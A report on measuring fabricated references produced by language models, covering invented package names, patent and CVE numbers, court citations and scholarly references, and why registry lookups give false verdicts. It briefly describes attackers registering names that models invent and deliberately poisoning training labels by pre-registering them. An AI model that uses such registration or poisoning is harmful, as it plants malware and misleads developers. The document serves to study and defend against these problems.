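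Larger tests gave worse results. Hillah and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that named obscure or invented Python libraries and gave them to six models. Of the 600 resulting programs, 244 imported something that wasn't on PyPI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 24 of its 100 programs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 51. When Djire and colleagues put fabricated names into their prompts, 80.9% to 95.2% of the Ruby packages the small models recommended did not exist.

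In such tests, the model often repeats a wrong package name that the user supplied. Failing to notice a user's mistake is a different fault from inventing a name, so the two need separate rates. Missing such mistakes still matters in practice because developers do misremember package names.

On ordinary tasks, the six models that Hillah and colleagues tested imported no invented packages in 1,134 programs. One of the six was CodeLlama 7B, an old and weak model that invented 26% of its package names in the test by Spracklen and colleagues. Its results probably differed because the tasks did. Hillah and colleagues took their ordinary tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems built around well-known libraries, so the models rarely had to think of a package themselves. Spracklen and colleagues asked for lists of packages, often for specialised tasks. A developer who already knows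 which library to use will probably see few invented names, even from a weak model, but one who asks the model to find a library runs a much greater risk.

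## What changes when identifiers are consecutive numbers, as with patents?

When a model invents a patent number, the number usually belongs to a real patent, because patent offices number their grants in sequence and nearly every number up to the latest one is taken. A successful lookup is therefore weak evidence that the reference is genuine. To detect the fabrication, a checker has to compare the patent under that number with the one the model described.

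### How occupancy limits a lookup

Occupancy is the share of well-formed identifiers in a range that a registry has assigned to a real item. If the occupancy is *d* and a model picks an identifier at random from the range, then:

probability of passing the existence check = *d*

probability of failing it = 1 − *d*

The main US patent series has passed 12 million, with a few gaps where the patent office withdrew a patent. Suppose *d* is 0.99. An existence check then catches about one invented number in 100. If a model cites 1,000 patents and invents 200 of them, the check would flag two on average, and it would flag none about 13% of the time.

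The share of citations that are invented can be estimated from the share that fail, but small errors change the estimate greatly. If every real citation passes, the share that fail is *q* = *p*(1 − *d*), where *p* is the share invented and *d* is the occupancy. Solving for *p* gives *p* = *q*/(1 − *d*), which is the Rogan–Gladen estimator for a checker with a sensitivity of 1 − *d* and no false alarms. With an occupancy of 0.99, two failures in 1,000 give the right answer, 20%. Assuming an occupancy of 0.98 instead would give 10%. Even at 0.99, a single mistyped real number that fails the check would add ten percentage points.

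An identity check avoids the problem. *Hallucinations and Hits* (Whitlock and Wetzel, 2026) cites US 7,819,247 B2, a combined laptop case and stand that Gonzalez patented on 26 October 2010. A randomly chosen number would almost never lead to a patent with that title and inventor. A matching date is weaker evidence because patent numbers rise with time. A model that had learned roughly which numbers were issued in 2010 could invent one from the right year every time, though it would still get the exact date wrong about 51 times in 52 because the office issues patents once a week.

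### Other identifiers on the same scale

PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, also numbers its records roughly in sequence. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers for software vulnerabilities, such as CVE-2016-3722, combine a year with a number of four or more digits. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) puts the number of CVEs at over 300,000.

The occupancies below are illustrations, not measurements:

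| Identifier | Assumption | Occupancy, % | Random inventions caught, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patent number | Few gaps below the latest number | 99 | 1 |
| PubMed number | Few gaps below the latest number | 95 | 5 |
| Reporter citation | An opinion starts every eight pages | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| CVE identifier | 300,000 assigned, from 27 years with 100,000 possible numbers each | 11 | 89 |
| PyPI package name | 857,000 packages, all with six-character names | 0.04 | 99.96 |
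| DOI | Publishers choose suffixes of any length | Near 0 | Near 100 |

The occupancy figure for reporters counts a page only if an opinion starts on it. If any page with an opinion on it counts, as it did for the grand jury citation, occupancy is close to 100%.

The choice of range can matter as much as the choice of registry. American patent applications have their own publication numbers, which combine the year with a seven-digit serial number that restarts each January. One of Whitlock and Wetzel's examples, US 2009/0159763 A1, was published on 25 June 2009, which suggests that the patent office used roughly 330,000 of nearly ten million possible serial numbers that year. A model that wrote seven random digits would fail a lookup about 97% of the time, but one that had learned to start the serial number with a zero and a low digit would nearly always pass.

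### Why invented identifiers are not random draws

Models produce identifiers from patterns in their training text, so some are far likelier than others. Let *g*(*x*) be the probability that a model writes identifier *x* when it invents one, and let *a*(*x*) be 1 if the registry has assigned *x* and 0 if not. Then:

probability of passing the existence check = sum over all *x* of *g*(*x*) × *a*(*x*)

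This probability equals *d* if the model generates numbers uniformly. If it generates more of them in crowded parts of the range, the probability is higher, and the table above overstates what a lookup can catch.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such clustering. The researchers asked ChatGPT 70 orthopaedic questions five times each, with web search available, and compared the resulting 2,736 references with PubMed. The PubMed number was wrong or missing in 37.28% of the references, more often than any other field. Some of the wrong numbers were off by only one or a few digits, and some led to a different article in the same journal or volume.

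They classed 7.13% of the references as fabricated, but that figure depends partly on occupancy. They counted a reference as fabricated if the study did not exist or was not in PubMed, or if the PubMed number belonged to no published study. A reference with a garbled number could therefore be classed as "fabricated" if no paper had that number, but only as "inaccurate" if another paper did. The same mistakes would have produced a higher fabrication rate in a registry with a smaller share of its numbers in use.

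DOIs are extremely sparse overall, but they can be dense under one publisher's prefix. The 2023 editorial *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence* describes a nonexistent paper that ChatGPT attributed to *JMIR Medical Education*. ChatGPT supplied two DOIs for it, and both led to real but unrelated articles from the same publisher. That publisher's suffixes are short numbers, so a model that produces the right prefix has a good chance of hitting a real article.

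Near misses also make some identity checks less reliable. The American patent office arranges each week's patents roughly by subject before numbering them. If a model gets the last digit of a patent number wrong, the number will probably lead to a patent with the same issue date and a related subject. Comparing dates or topics could miss the error, but comparing inventors would usually reveal it. A fabricated package name that is close to a real one is easier to detect than a near-miss patent number, because most slight misspellings of package names are unregistered.

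Researchers can measure the pass rate instead of assuming it by checking references they already know are invented, for example because no patent has the stated title and inventor. The share of these references whose numbers belong to real patents is the effective occupancy for the model and task tested.

### Vulnerability identifiers and medical codes

Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) came close to making this measurement for CVE identifiers in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*. Between April and June 2024, they generated 100 unassigned identifiers with a script and asked ChatGPT for each one's security advisory. It wrote a believable advisory for 97 of them. When asked whether the identifiers were real, ChatGPT did not flag any as fake.

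They then gave ChatGPT its own invented advisories and asked which CVE each one described. Ten of the 100 identifiers it gave existed, so a lookup would have caught the other 90. This almost exactly matches the table's prediction for random choices, but the match may be partly luck, since a sample of 100 is compatible with a pass rate from about 5% to 18%. ChatGPT may also have sometimes repeated the unassigned identifier that had prompted the advisory, which would lower the pass rate.

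Real identifiers didn't help ChatGPT much either. It wrote believable advisories for 96 of 100 real CVEs, but 95 of the 100 had nothing in common with the official text. A user who started from a real identifier would therefore have had a citation that passed an existence check and a description that was almost certainly wrong. ChatGPT did far better when given official advisories, naming the correct identifier for 94 of 100. Abdullah and colleagues don't explain the difference.

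Retrieval can produce this mismatch even when every identifier is real. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* asked models about 500 CVEs but supplied information about a different CVE each time. The models often accepted the wrong record and reasoned from it.

Medical codes, which hospitals and insurers use to record diagnoses and procedures, can also exist but be wrong for the case. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (2026) tested 33 models on the International Classification of Primary Care. Most invented almost no codes, possibly because the prompt included search engine results. But the models seldom declined to choose a code, and some assigned one even to unintelligible text.

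An earlier test asked models to recall billing codes from their descriptions. According to the summary in *AI integration in nephrology*, GPT-4 did best, but it gave the exact code only 33.9% of the time for ICD-10-CM, the American system for diagnoses. Its wrong answers were often codes for similar conditions, and some did not exist. That paper reports 99% accuracy in its own test of ChatGPT 4.0 on kidney diagnoses, so results for one specialty are a poor guide to the whole system. Clinical trial numbers would suit the same kind of test, but nobody seems to have published one.

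### What is known about invented patents

No large audit of invented patent citations appears to exist either. The most direct evidence is one user's experience, which can't establish a rate. In a July 2025 post on Google's developer forum, *The Gemini series (especially DeepResearch) hallucinates very severely in patent retrieval tasks*, the user described asking Gemini's research agent for the closest existing patent to a given one. The agent named a patent, compared the two in detail and concluded that one could invalidate the other. The user could not find the supposed patent by its title, applicant or abstract, and the link was wrong. Repeated attempts produced a correct number and description only once. The user suspected a bug in the search tool.

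Formal studies have mostly measured things other than fabricated patent references. Whitlock and Wetzel compared five chatbots as aids for prior-art searches, which look for earlier inventions that could defeat a patent application, and concluded that people need to verify the results. *Novel or Not?* (2026) introduces PatEx-Gym, where agents search a supplied collection of documents, so it doesn't test whether they can recall patent numbers. The Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property's *AI and Patent Searches* (2026) estimates that AI tools find two thirds to three quarters of the relevant documents in a typical search, which measures how many documents the tools miss rather than how many they make up.

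*PatRe* (2026) reports "fabrication" rates for unfounded objections, rather than for invented patent numbers. In the study, models wrote the letters in which patent examiners explain their objections. For objections that an invention is not new, the false-positive rate was 47.5%. Models often claimed that applications deserving approval conflicted with earlier work. The earlier work doesn't support such an objection, and this can happen even if every patent number in the letter is correct.

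Patent offices have dealt mainly with invented court cases. In 2024, the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued guidance warning its two tribunals about hallucination and citations to non-existent cases. Anyone who signs a submission must first make a reasonable inquiry, and assuming that an AI tool is accurate does not count as one, according to a summary by the lawyers Kukkonen, Mishaga and Dhungana. The invented material in the patent infringement suit between Lexos and Overstock also consisted of quotations and legal citations, and a judge demanded an explanation for it, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025).

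*Likely to confuse* (Hood, 2026) describes four British trade mark decisions from 2025. In one, a litigant cited "Combit Software GmbH v Commit Business Solutions [2014] EWHC 3605" and "Speciality European Pharma Ltd v Doncaster Pharmaceuticals Group Ltd [2015] EWHC 2556". Hood writes that neither case was real. But both pairs of companies did go to court, the first before the European Union's Court of Justice and the second before the English Court of Appeal. English High Court judgments also receive consecutive numbers each year, so the two numbers probably belong to other judgments. A search for the name alone or the number alone could therefore have found a real case, just as it could find a real patent.

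In another of the four disputes, a litigant used ChatGPT to help prepare a list of cases. The cases were all real, but three of the quotations did not appear in them. Phillip Johnson, who decided the appeal in the UK Intellectual Property Office's *BL O/0559/25* (2025), counted invented quotations as fabrication, along with citing a real case for a point that has no basis in it. This definition covers much more than the fabricated references that a registry can detect. Johnson recommended that the office warn parties about AI, but Hood found that it had issued no guidance by February 2026.

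Two rulings by the European Patent Office's appeal boards concern chatbot answers as evidence, not invented patents. In T 0535/21, a board held that a statement from Microsoft Copilot needed support from independent sources, as the law firm GJE explains. In T 1193/23, a board decided that ChatGPT's answers do not represent what a skilled person in the field would understand, according to IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person*.

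Models may invent patents more often than the few public examples suggest. A lawyer who looks up an invented court case often finds nothing and has a reason to complain, but one who looks up an invented patent number usually finds a patent. The law firm Finnegan argued in 2026 that the harder problem is a real patent summarised in a way that changes what it teaches, which checking the number would not reveal.

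### How to test patent citations

A sound test would ask a model with no search access for patents on a range of subjects and require a country, number, kind code, title, inventor and date for each. The country has to come first because different offices use the same numbers for different inventions. The kind code shows the type of document. In the United States, A1 marks a published application, and B1 and B2 mark granted patents.

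A checker should distinguish patent applications from granted patents. A published application may never become a patent, so a model that calls it one has made an error even though the document exists. If the patent office grants the patent, it has a new number and often narrower claims than the application. A test of whether the document supports a statement must therefore use the version the model cited.

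Inventors also often seek protection for one invention in several countries, which produces a family of related patents. If a model gives the title and inventor of an American patent with the number of the European patent in the same family, the number is wrong but the invention is real. The test should record this answer as a family match. Counting it as a fabrication would inflate the fabrication rate, and counting it as fully correct would hide an error that could matter in court, since the two patents may have different claims.

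The identity check works better with the inventor and title together than with either alone, because many patents have generic titles such as "Portable laptop stand" and a prolific inventor may have hundreds of patents. A number with no description should go in a separate category, because a successful lookup would be almost no evidence of whether the model had invented the number.

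## When does a registry check give the wrong verdict?

A lookup shows only whether one database returned a match for one string on one day. That is narrower than whether the reference exists, which, as Zhao and colleagues say, has a yes-or-no answer. The lookup can be wrong because the registry has gaps or has changed, the program misread or mismatched the reference, or an invented reference has been added to the registry. Even checks of package names, which look like the simplest case, needed a good deal of correction.

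### Real items that the registry lacks

CourtListener has nearly every published precedential opinion, but lawyers also cite unpublished ones, often by numbers that only Westlaw or Lexis assigns. The test portion of the benchmark by Liu and colleagues contains 129 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup doesn't find. When checking the briefs with search tools, Qwen3.5 flagged 65.9% of these citations as fabricated, and GPT-5 flagged 24.0%. GPT-5 did better because it tried other sources before deciding. It confirmed 24 of the citations that way and left 60 undecided, which was reasonable given what it could find.

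Across the whole test portion, only 47.6% of the items GPT-5 flagged were ones the researchers had labelled as errors. But not all the other flags were false alarms, because the AI checks also found more than ten typos that lawyers had made in these briefs before ChatGPT existed.

A subscription to Westlaw would settle many of the undecided cases. American court opinions are in the public domain, but PACER, the federal courts' records system, charges by the page, and commercial providers can bill up to $100 for a query. Free databases also lack the official page numbers, so nobody can use them to confirm that a quotation is on the cited page. Liu and colleagues point out that this affects people without a lawyer most, since they are the most likely to draft with a chatbot and the least likely to have a subscription.

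The gap is partly a matter of policy, as Canada shows. Canadian law societies maintain CanLII, a free database that covers all the country's courts and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. One Canadian decision could therefore describe checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII". A search can still miss older cases that are real.

No single database lists all scholarly work. In their audit of published papers, Zhao and colleagues first looked up titles in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found no match for 4.9% of references. Removing non-academic sources and repairing badly extracted titles cut that to 1.54%, before they searched Google Scholar. So more than two thirds of the original failures were either not academic references or real ones that the program had misread.

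A real reference to a work in another language can fail the check because authors may translate the title or leave it in the original. For biomedical papers, Zhao, Wang and colleagues address this in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* by ignoring any reference to a venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This removes many false alarms but also references to journals that a model made up, since an invented journal would rarely have appeared before 2023.

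Another way to avoid gaps is to check only references that have an identifier. The Lancet audit of biomedical papers did this, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, and so left about 28 million of its 125.6 million references unchecked.

Human checkers can't always tell whether a reference is real. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), *Nature*'s news team examined the 100 most suspicious of about 4,000 publications that an AI tool had screened. In 65 of them, the team found at least one reference that didn't seem to point to a real publication. In 22, the references were genuine. The team could not decide about the other 13, some of which cited articles in non-English regional journals.

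### Misread and mismatched references

The retracted 17.0% "phantom" rate for surveys of language-model research came almost entirely from errors of this kind. İlter had originally extracted the citations from PDF files. For the corrected version, he traced all 939 supposed phantoms back to the surveys' original bibliography files and found that none was a fabrication. The new program confirmed 652 of them as real works. Another 208 matched no reference at all and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines.

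The original check flagged hundreds of real works. In one common fault, the PDF conversion dropped the space after a DOI, so the program looked up the DOI with a web address stuck to the end. The extraction also recovered nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, so the program never checked nine of the 13 fabrications that İlter later found.

Sometimes the publisher causes the wrong verdict. The Association for Computing Machinery displays some unregistered identifiers beginning with 10.5555 as if they were DOIs. These identifiers will fail a DOI lookup even when an author copies them correctly.

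Matching can also wrongly attach an invented reference to a real record. Naddaf and Quill report that Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited his work. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said the reference came from a language model's suggestion.

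İlter found an even harder case in a survey that cites Self-Refine, a real paper about models that revise their own answers. The identifier is correct, but the author list is invented and the title has "with GPT-4" added. Looking up the identifier confirms the reference, and a title search may too, because many programs allow an added subtitle. Zhao and colleagues, for example, accept a match if the longer title begins or ends with the shorter one. Comparing authors would expose this reference, but İlter's automatic author comparison caught only two of nine such references, because in most cases the altered title no longer led to the real paper.

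Tools that people can use today make both kinds of error. For *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, a July 2026 review, Fidan Badalova and Philipp Mayr ran five of them on 104 references that they had checked by hand:

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
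| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker and CheckIfExist missed almost none of the problem references, but they flagged about half of the real ones. HalRef flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the real ones, so its flags didn't help tell them apart on this sample. The correction formula for imperfect checkers can't correct for this.

These results may be too harsh. The references came from only three documents, one of which supplied 26 of the 33 problem references, and HalRef is built for papers in one conference's format. The problem references also include wrong DOIs and mismatched venues, so the test covers more than fabricated references. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to poor extraction from PDFs, sensitivity to formatting, incomplete database coverage and limits on automated queries, but they don't measure how much each contributes.

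Such false alarms can inflate the counts in large audits. Manual checks in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates as fabricated. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) matched titles from nearly 18,000 computational-linguistics papers against several databases. They flagged 2,950 papers and found a fabrication in 295.

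Several flags in one paper are much stronger evidence of fabrication than a single flag. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabrication in 5.45% of papers with one flagged reference, 61% of those with four, and all ten papers with nine or more. If each flag independently had a 5.45% chance of being right, only about 20% of papers with four flags would contain a fabrication. Fabrications evidently cluster in certain papers more than matching errors do. A journal with little time could start with the papers that have several flags, though it would miss many fabrications, since 123 of the 295 papers had only one flag.

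### What a second check changed for package names

When Churilov rechecked his own results in November 2026, he removed a fifth of the package mentions he had counted as invented. Package names should still be easier to check than papers, because the identifier is one short string and PyPI and npm have complete records of the packages they offer.

Earlier versions of the study compared the names with package lists from 2025. This time he queried the live registries, using two lookup services for each. Before the first query, he fixed the definitions and the main statistical test in a written plan, and he logged later changes and the reasons for them. Only his own records show when he wrote the plan, but he published both the plan and the log.

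Adding up his counts for the five models gives 7,955 supposed inventions before the recheck and 6,363 after it. The other 1,592 dropped out for these reasons:

| Reason | Mentions | Share, % |
|---|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 906 | 57 |
| Name that the registry's rules forbid | 305 | 19 |
| Package that already existed when the model named it | 299 | 19 |
| Unknown | 75 | 5 |
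| Other | 7 | Under 1 |

Most of the error came from treating the module name in a correct import statement as a package name. Even a perfect copy of PyPI would not have prevented this, because the lookup correctly found no package with that name. Outdated lists caused less than a fifth of the error.

Excluding the forbidden names, such as those containing spaces or line breaks, is more debatable. Churilov leaves them out because they can't be real install targets, but a model that writes an impossible name may still have made it up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 169 such mentions and GPT-5.4-mini had seven, so counting them would roughly halve the difference between the two models' rates.

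### When the registry changes

A package name that is unregistered in April may be registered by November. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date with the time when the model produced the name. Of the 2,282 names that were unregistered when the model produced them, 25 had been registered by November. A November lookup without the dates would have counted all 25 as real.

At least one of the 25 carried malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name, and a third contained no code. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so the number of attacks is unknown. Researchers and defenders register names too, and some of the packages may be ordinary projects that happen to have the same name.

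About 1% in six months is too little to distort a fabrication rate much. The effect should be larger if someone rechecks old output after several years. For a developer, even one malicious package can matter more than the average.

Churilov could also test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them, because his list of names that all five models invent was public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November. During that time, people registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each. This is mildly reassuring for researchers who want to share their data, but the main comparison was too small to reliably detect a rise from 1% to anything below about 10.5%.

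Deletions also make registry checks unreliable. The models suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages. npm had replaced 13 of these packages with harmless placeholders, so a simple lookup returns "exists". PyPI had removed the other ten entirely, so the same lookup returns "not found", even though the two groups have nearly identical histories. Churilov classes the removed PyPI packages as unknown because their creation dates are gone.

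Papers change less, but authors sometimes rename them. When İlter checked references to arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, he compared the cited title with both the latest title and the original one. Checking only the latest would have flagged correct references to earlier versions.

### Invented references that get into the registry

Registering an invented package name turns it into a real package. An invented paper can acquire a database record, though this doesn't make the paper real. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (aarontay, 2025) explains that Google Scholar extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them to papers it already has. If it finds no match, it can create a stub marked "[CITATION]" with whatever details the citing paper gave. These stubs are useful for real books and reports that aren't online, but an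 invented paper can get one too, with a citation count. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar apparently don't create such records.

aarontay examined a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, which suggests that human copying errors played a part, although those papers came from such poor sources that the dates may be wrong. When asked to find the paper, the free version of ChatGPT said that it existed and pointed to a web page that merely cited it. Sakai and colleagues give a second example: a supposed 2024 conference paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" that has a Google Scholar record and has misled at least two sets of authors into citing it.

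Invented references with Google Scholar records appear to be getting more common. Zhao and colleagues measured how many references match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as citations, and found a steep rise since 2024 in all four of their collections. They counted a record even if only one paper mentioned the title, possibly the same paper they were checking. The rise therefore shows how easily an invented reference gets a record, but not how often other authors copy it.

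To avoid flagging real works that aren't online, Zhao and colleagues accept a reference if its Google Scholar stub has at least three citations or its title appears in at least three records. An invented paper can therefore pass if three authors cite it. They chose this rule to keep their estimate conservative, and changing the threshold to two made little difference to the trend. But the undercount will grow if more authors copy invented references.

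Models may also learn these references from their training data. Zhao and colleagues warn of this loop, while aarontay doubts that it matters much, because any one false reference is a tiny part of the data. Neither tests the idea. Churilov notes that an attacker could cause a similar problem deliberately with packages. Some training methods use the registry to label package names as real or invented, so an attacker who registers an invented name before it is labelled would teach the model that the name is correct.

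Courts can add false citations to the legal record. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that a federal appeals court vacated an injunction and reassigned the case in October 2026 after the judge's orders cited invented parties, invented quotations and a nonexistent case. A search by volume and page should still expose a false citation in a court order, because the invented case has no opinion to find. But someone who searches the full text of court documents for the case's name may find it in a genuine order and conclude that the case is real.

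### Which verdicts are safe?

"Exists" is the riskier verdict for software, because an attacker may have registered the invented name. A developer should also check when the package appeared, who publishes it and whether it does what the model described. For papers and cases, "exists" is safe only if the title, the authors or parties, and the identifier all lead to the same record.

An "absent" verdict is fairly safe for an exact package name that someone has tried to install, provided that two lookup services agree and the registry hasn't deleted the package. For a paper or an unpublished opinion, the verdict should only prompt a manual search. A false alarm can seriously harm an honest author. Naddaf and Quill report that, after manual checks of citations flagged by a screening tool, the chairs of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejected every submission in which they found a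 hallucinated reference.

A checker also needs a third verdict, "unknown", for failed lookups and for items that the registry could not be expected to contain. The Thai statute benchmark excludes such citations from its rates. İlter reports them, and separates references he searched for and didn't find from those he couldn't check. Four references were still unresolved after the manual review, but counting them all as fabricated would raise his rate only from 0.14% to 0.19%.

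## How many invented references reach published papers and court filings?

In August 2025, between about one in 500 and one in 50 references in four large collections of scientific papers were probably fabricated, depending on the collection. A second audit of one of these collections gave a rate about twenty times lower, apparently because it left out the references most likely to be invented. Nobody has a comparable rate for court filings, only a list of cases in which a court noticed fabricated references.

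### From a model's answer to a finished document

In a prompted test, researchers count every reference the model produces. The author of a paper finds many references without a model, ignores some of the model's suggestions, and may look up the others and drop those that don't exist. As a rough approximation:

published rate = *m* × *f* × *k*

where *m* is the share of references that come from a model, *f* the share of those that the model invented, and *k* the share of inventions that nobody removes. If authors took 10% of their references from a model that invents 10%, and caught six in ten of the inventions, 0.4% of published references would be fabricated.

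Zhao and colleagues therefore treat rates from prompted tests as an upper bound. The formula also shows how fabricated references can become more common in papers while models improve. If a new model fabricates references half as often but authors take three times as many references from it, the published rate goes up.

### Counting the excess over 2022

Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three preprint servers: arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

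The researchers excluded the 18.2% of references that had no title and searched for the rest in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. GPT-4o-mini then removed non-academic works and repaired badly extracted titles before the researchers searched Google Scholar. The searches check only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors passes.

Some real references always fail such a search. Instead of judging each one, the researchers measured how much more often references failed after the release of ChatGPT than before. They fitted this model:

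probability that a reference has no match = *α* + *γᵥ* + *εₜ*

Here *α* is a constant, and *γᵥ* adjusts for the journal or conference that the reference names, since databases cover some much better than others. The baseline excess in month *t* is *εₜ*, which is zero by definition in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Suppose 0.10% of references had no match in November 2022 and 0.37% have none now. The excess is 0.27 percentage points, so about 73% of the references now unmatched (0.27 / 0.37) are probably fabricated. This method can estimate the overall rate of fabrication, but it can't identify which references are fabricated.

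The results for August 2025 were:

| Collection | References audited, millions | Excess rate, % | Excess references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 | 0.27 | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central rate of 0.27% comes from a random tenth of its recent papers. But the count of 8,140 appears to cover the whole collection, since the two figures together imply about three million references a month. SSRN has by far the highest rate but adds little to the total, because its figures imply only about 40,000 references that month.

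Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections for 2025. Their data end in August, so they projected the last four months from an exponential curve. Even if the monthly count had stayed at its August level, those months would account for about a third of the total.

Most affected papers contain only a few fabrications. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers with unmatched references making up no more than a tenth of their list rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Papers with unmatched references tended to have small author teams and less experienced senior authors. On arXiv, last authors on papers with probable fabrications had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers.

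The researchers estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions later published in journals, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. This second figure leaves out any preprints that journals rejected because of their references.

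### Would the baseline have stayed flat?

The estimate assumes that without language models, references would have kept failing the search at the November 2022 rate. In favour of this assumption, the failure rate was fairly steady from 2020 to late 2022 in all four collections, even though they differ in field and in how references were extracted. It then rose in all four, most steeply from mid-2024.

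That steadiness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers checked all the papers against databases that had had more time to add the works cited in older ones. By 2025, an obscure book cited in 2021 had had four years to enter a database or collect the three citations that the Google Scholar rule requires, while a similar book first cited in August 2025 had had almost no time. More references could therefore fail the check in recent months even if nobody had invented any. This delay would mostly affect the last few months of data, so it doesn't easily explain a rise that began more than a year earlier, but it could exaggerate the August figures. Checking each year's papers against the databases as they stood soon after publication would test this.

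Authors may also have started citing different kinds of work. The venue adjustment accounts for a shift towards poorly indexed journals, but not for changes in what authors cite from the same journal. SSRN had an influx of papers from outside the social sciences, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis on its social science papers alone and found a similar rise. Changing the matching thresholds made little difference in any collection.

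In the best test of the assumption, eight students searched the web, without help from language models, for 100 unmatched references per collection from the third quarter of 2025. If the baseline had risen a lot, they should have found many more real works than predicted. In all four collections, the predicted share of fabrications was within the 95% confidence interval of what the students found. But with 100 references, the interval is wide enough that a moderate rise in the baseline could go unnoticed. If 70 were fabricated, for example, it would run from about 60% to 78%. The students could also have mistaken a real work that isn't online for a fabrication.

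Language models are the most likely main cause of the rise in fabrication, given its timing and the link between unmatched references and AI-assisted writing. The excess on arXiv is larger in subfields where a detector finds more AI-assisted writing in abstracts (a correlation of 0.44), and papers with more signs of such writing have more unmatched references. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, could also have become more active. The exact rates are less certain, but if the failure rate of real references started near 0.1%, it would have had to grow severalfold in under three years to explain most of the PubMed Central excess.

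### A twentyfold disagreement

*Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), reports an audit of 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

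Their program retrieved the record under each PubMed number and compared it with the reference. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, screened the mismatches to remove references that were merely abbreviated or badly formatted. The program then searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had it, and as an error if the work existed but the number was wrong. Three reviewers checked 500 of the results without seeing the program's classifications. They found that 91% of the references it called fabricated were fabricated, a measure known as precision. The researchers did not measure the program's sensitivity.

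Topaz and colleagues give their rate as 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025. Their papers had an average of about 39 checked references each, so 10,000 papers had about 393,000, and the rate per checked reference is 51.3 / 393,000, or 0.013%. The estimates for PubMed Central then compare as follows:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August 2025 | October to December 2025 |
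| Fabricated, % of references checked | 0.27 | 0.013 |
| Fabricated references per month | 8,140 | About 340 |

The last figure assumes an average monthly number of papers. The first estimate is about 21 times the second per reference and 24 times per month. Removing the false alarms implied by 91% precision would lower the second rate to about 0.012% and widen the gap slightly. The second estimate also covers a later period, which probably narrows the gap because fabrication was still increasing.

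Most of the difference probably comes from which references each team could check. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, so an invented reference enters the *Lancet* audit only if someone attached another paper's number to it. A model can do this by inventing one, since most numbers in the PubMed sequence belong to some paper. But a reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) pointed out that few journals ask authors for PubMed numbers, so publishers or PubMed Central probably add most of them. When their matching software works properly, it finds no number for an invented reference, and the audit skips it.

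Topaz and colleagues describe the 28.5 million references without a PubMed number as mainly websites, books and other works that PubMed doesn't index. Even if they are right, this group could contain most of the fabrications. If 0.27% of all references in the collection were fabricated, 10,000 papers would contain about 1,370 fabrications, but the *Lancet* audit found 51. The same papers have about 115,000 references without a PubMed number, and the two audits' results would match if about 1.1% of those were fabricated. Checking a few thousand by hand would show whether that rate is right.

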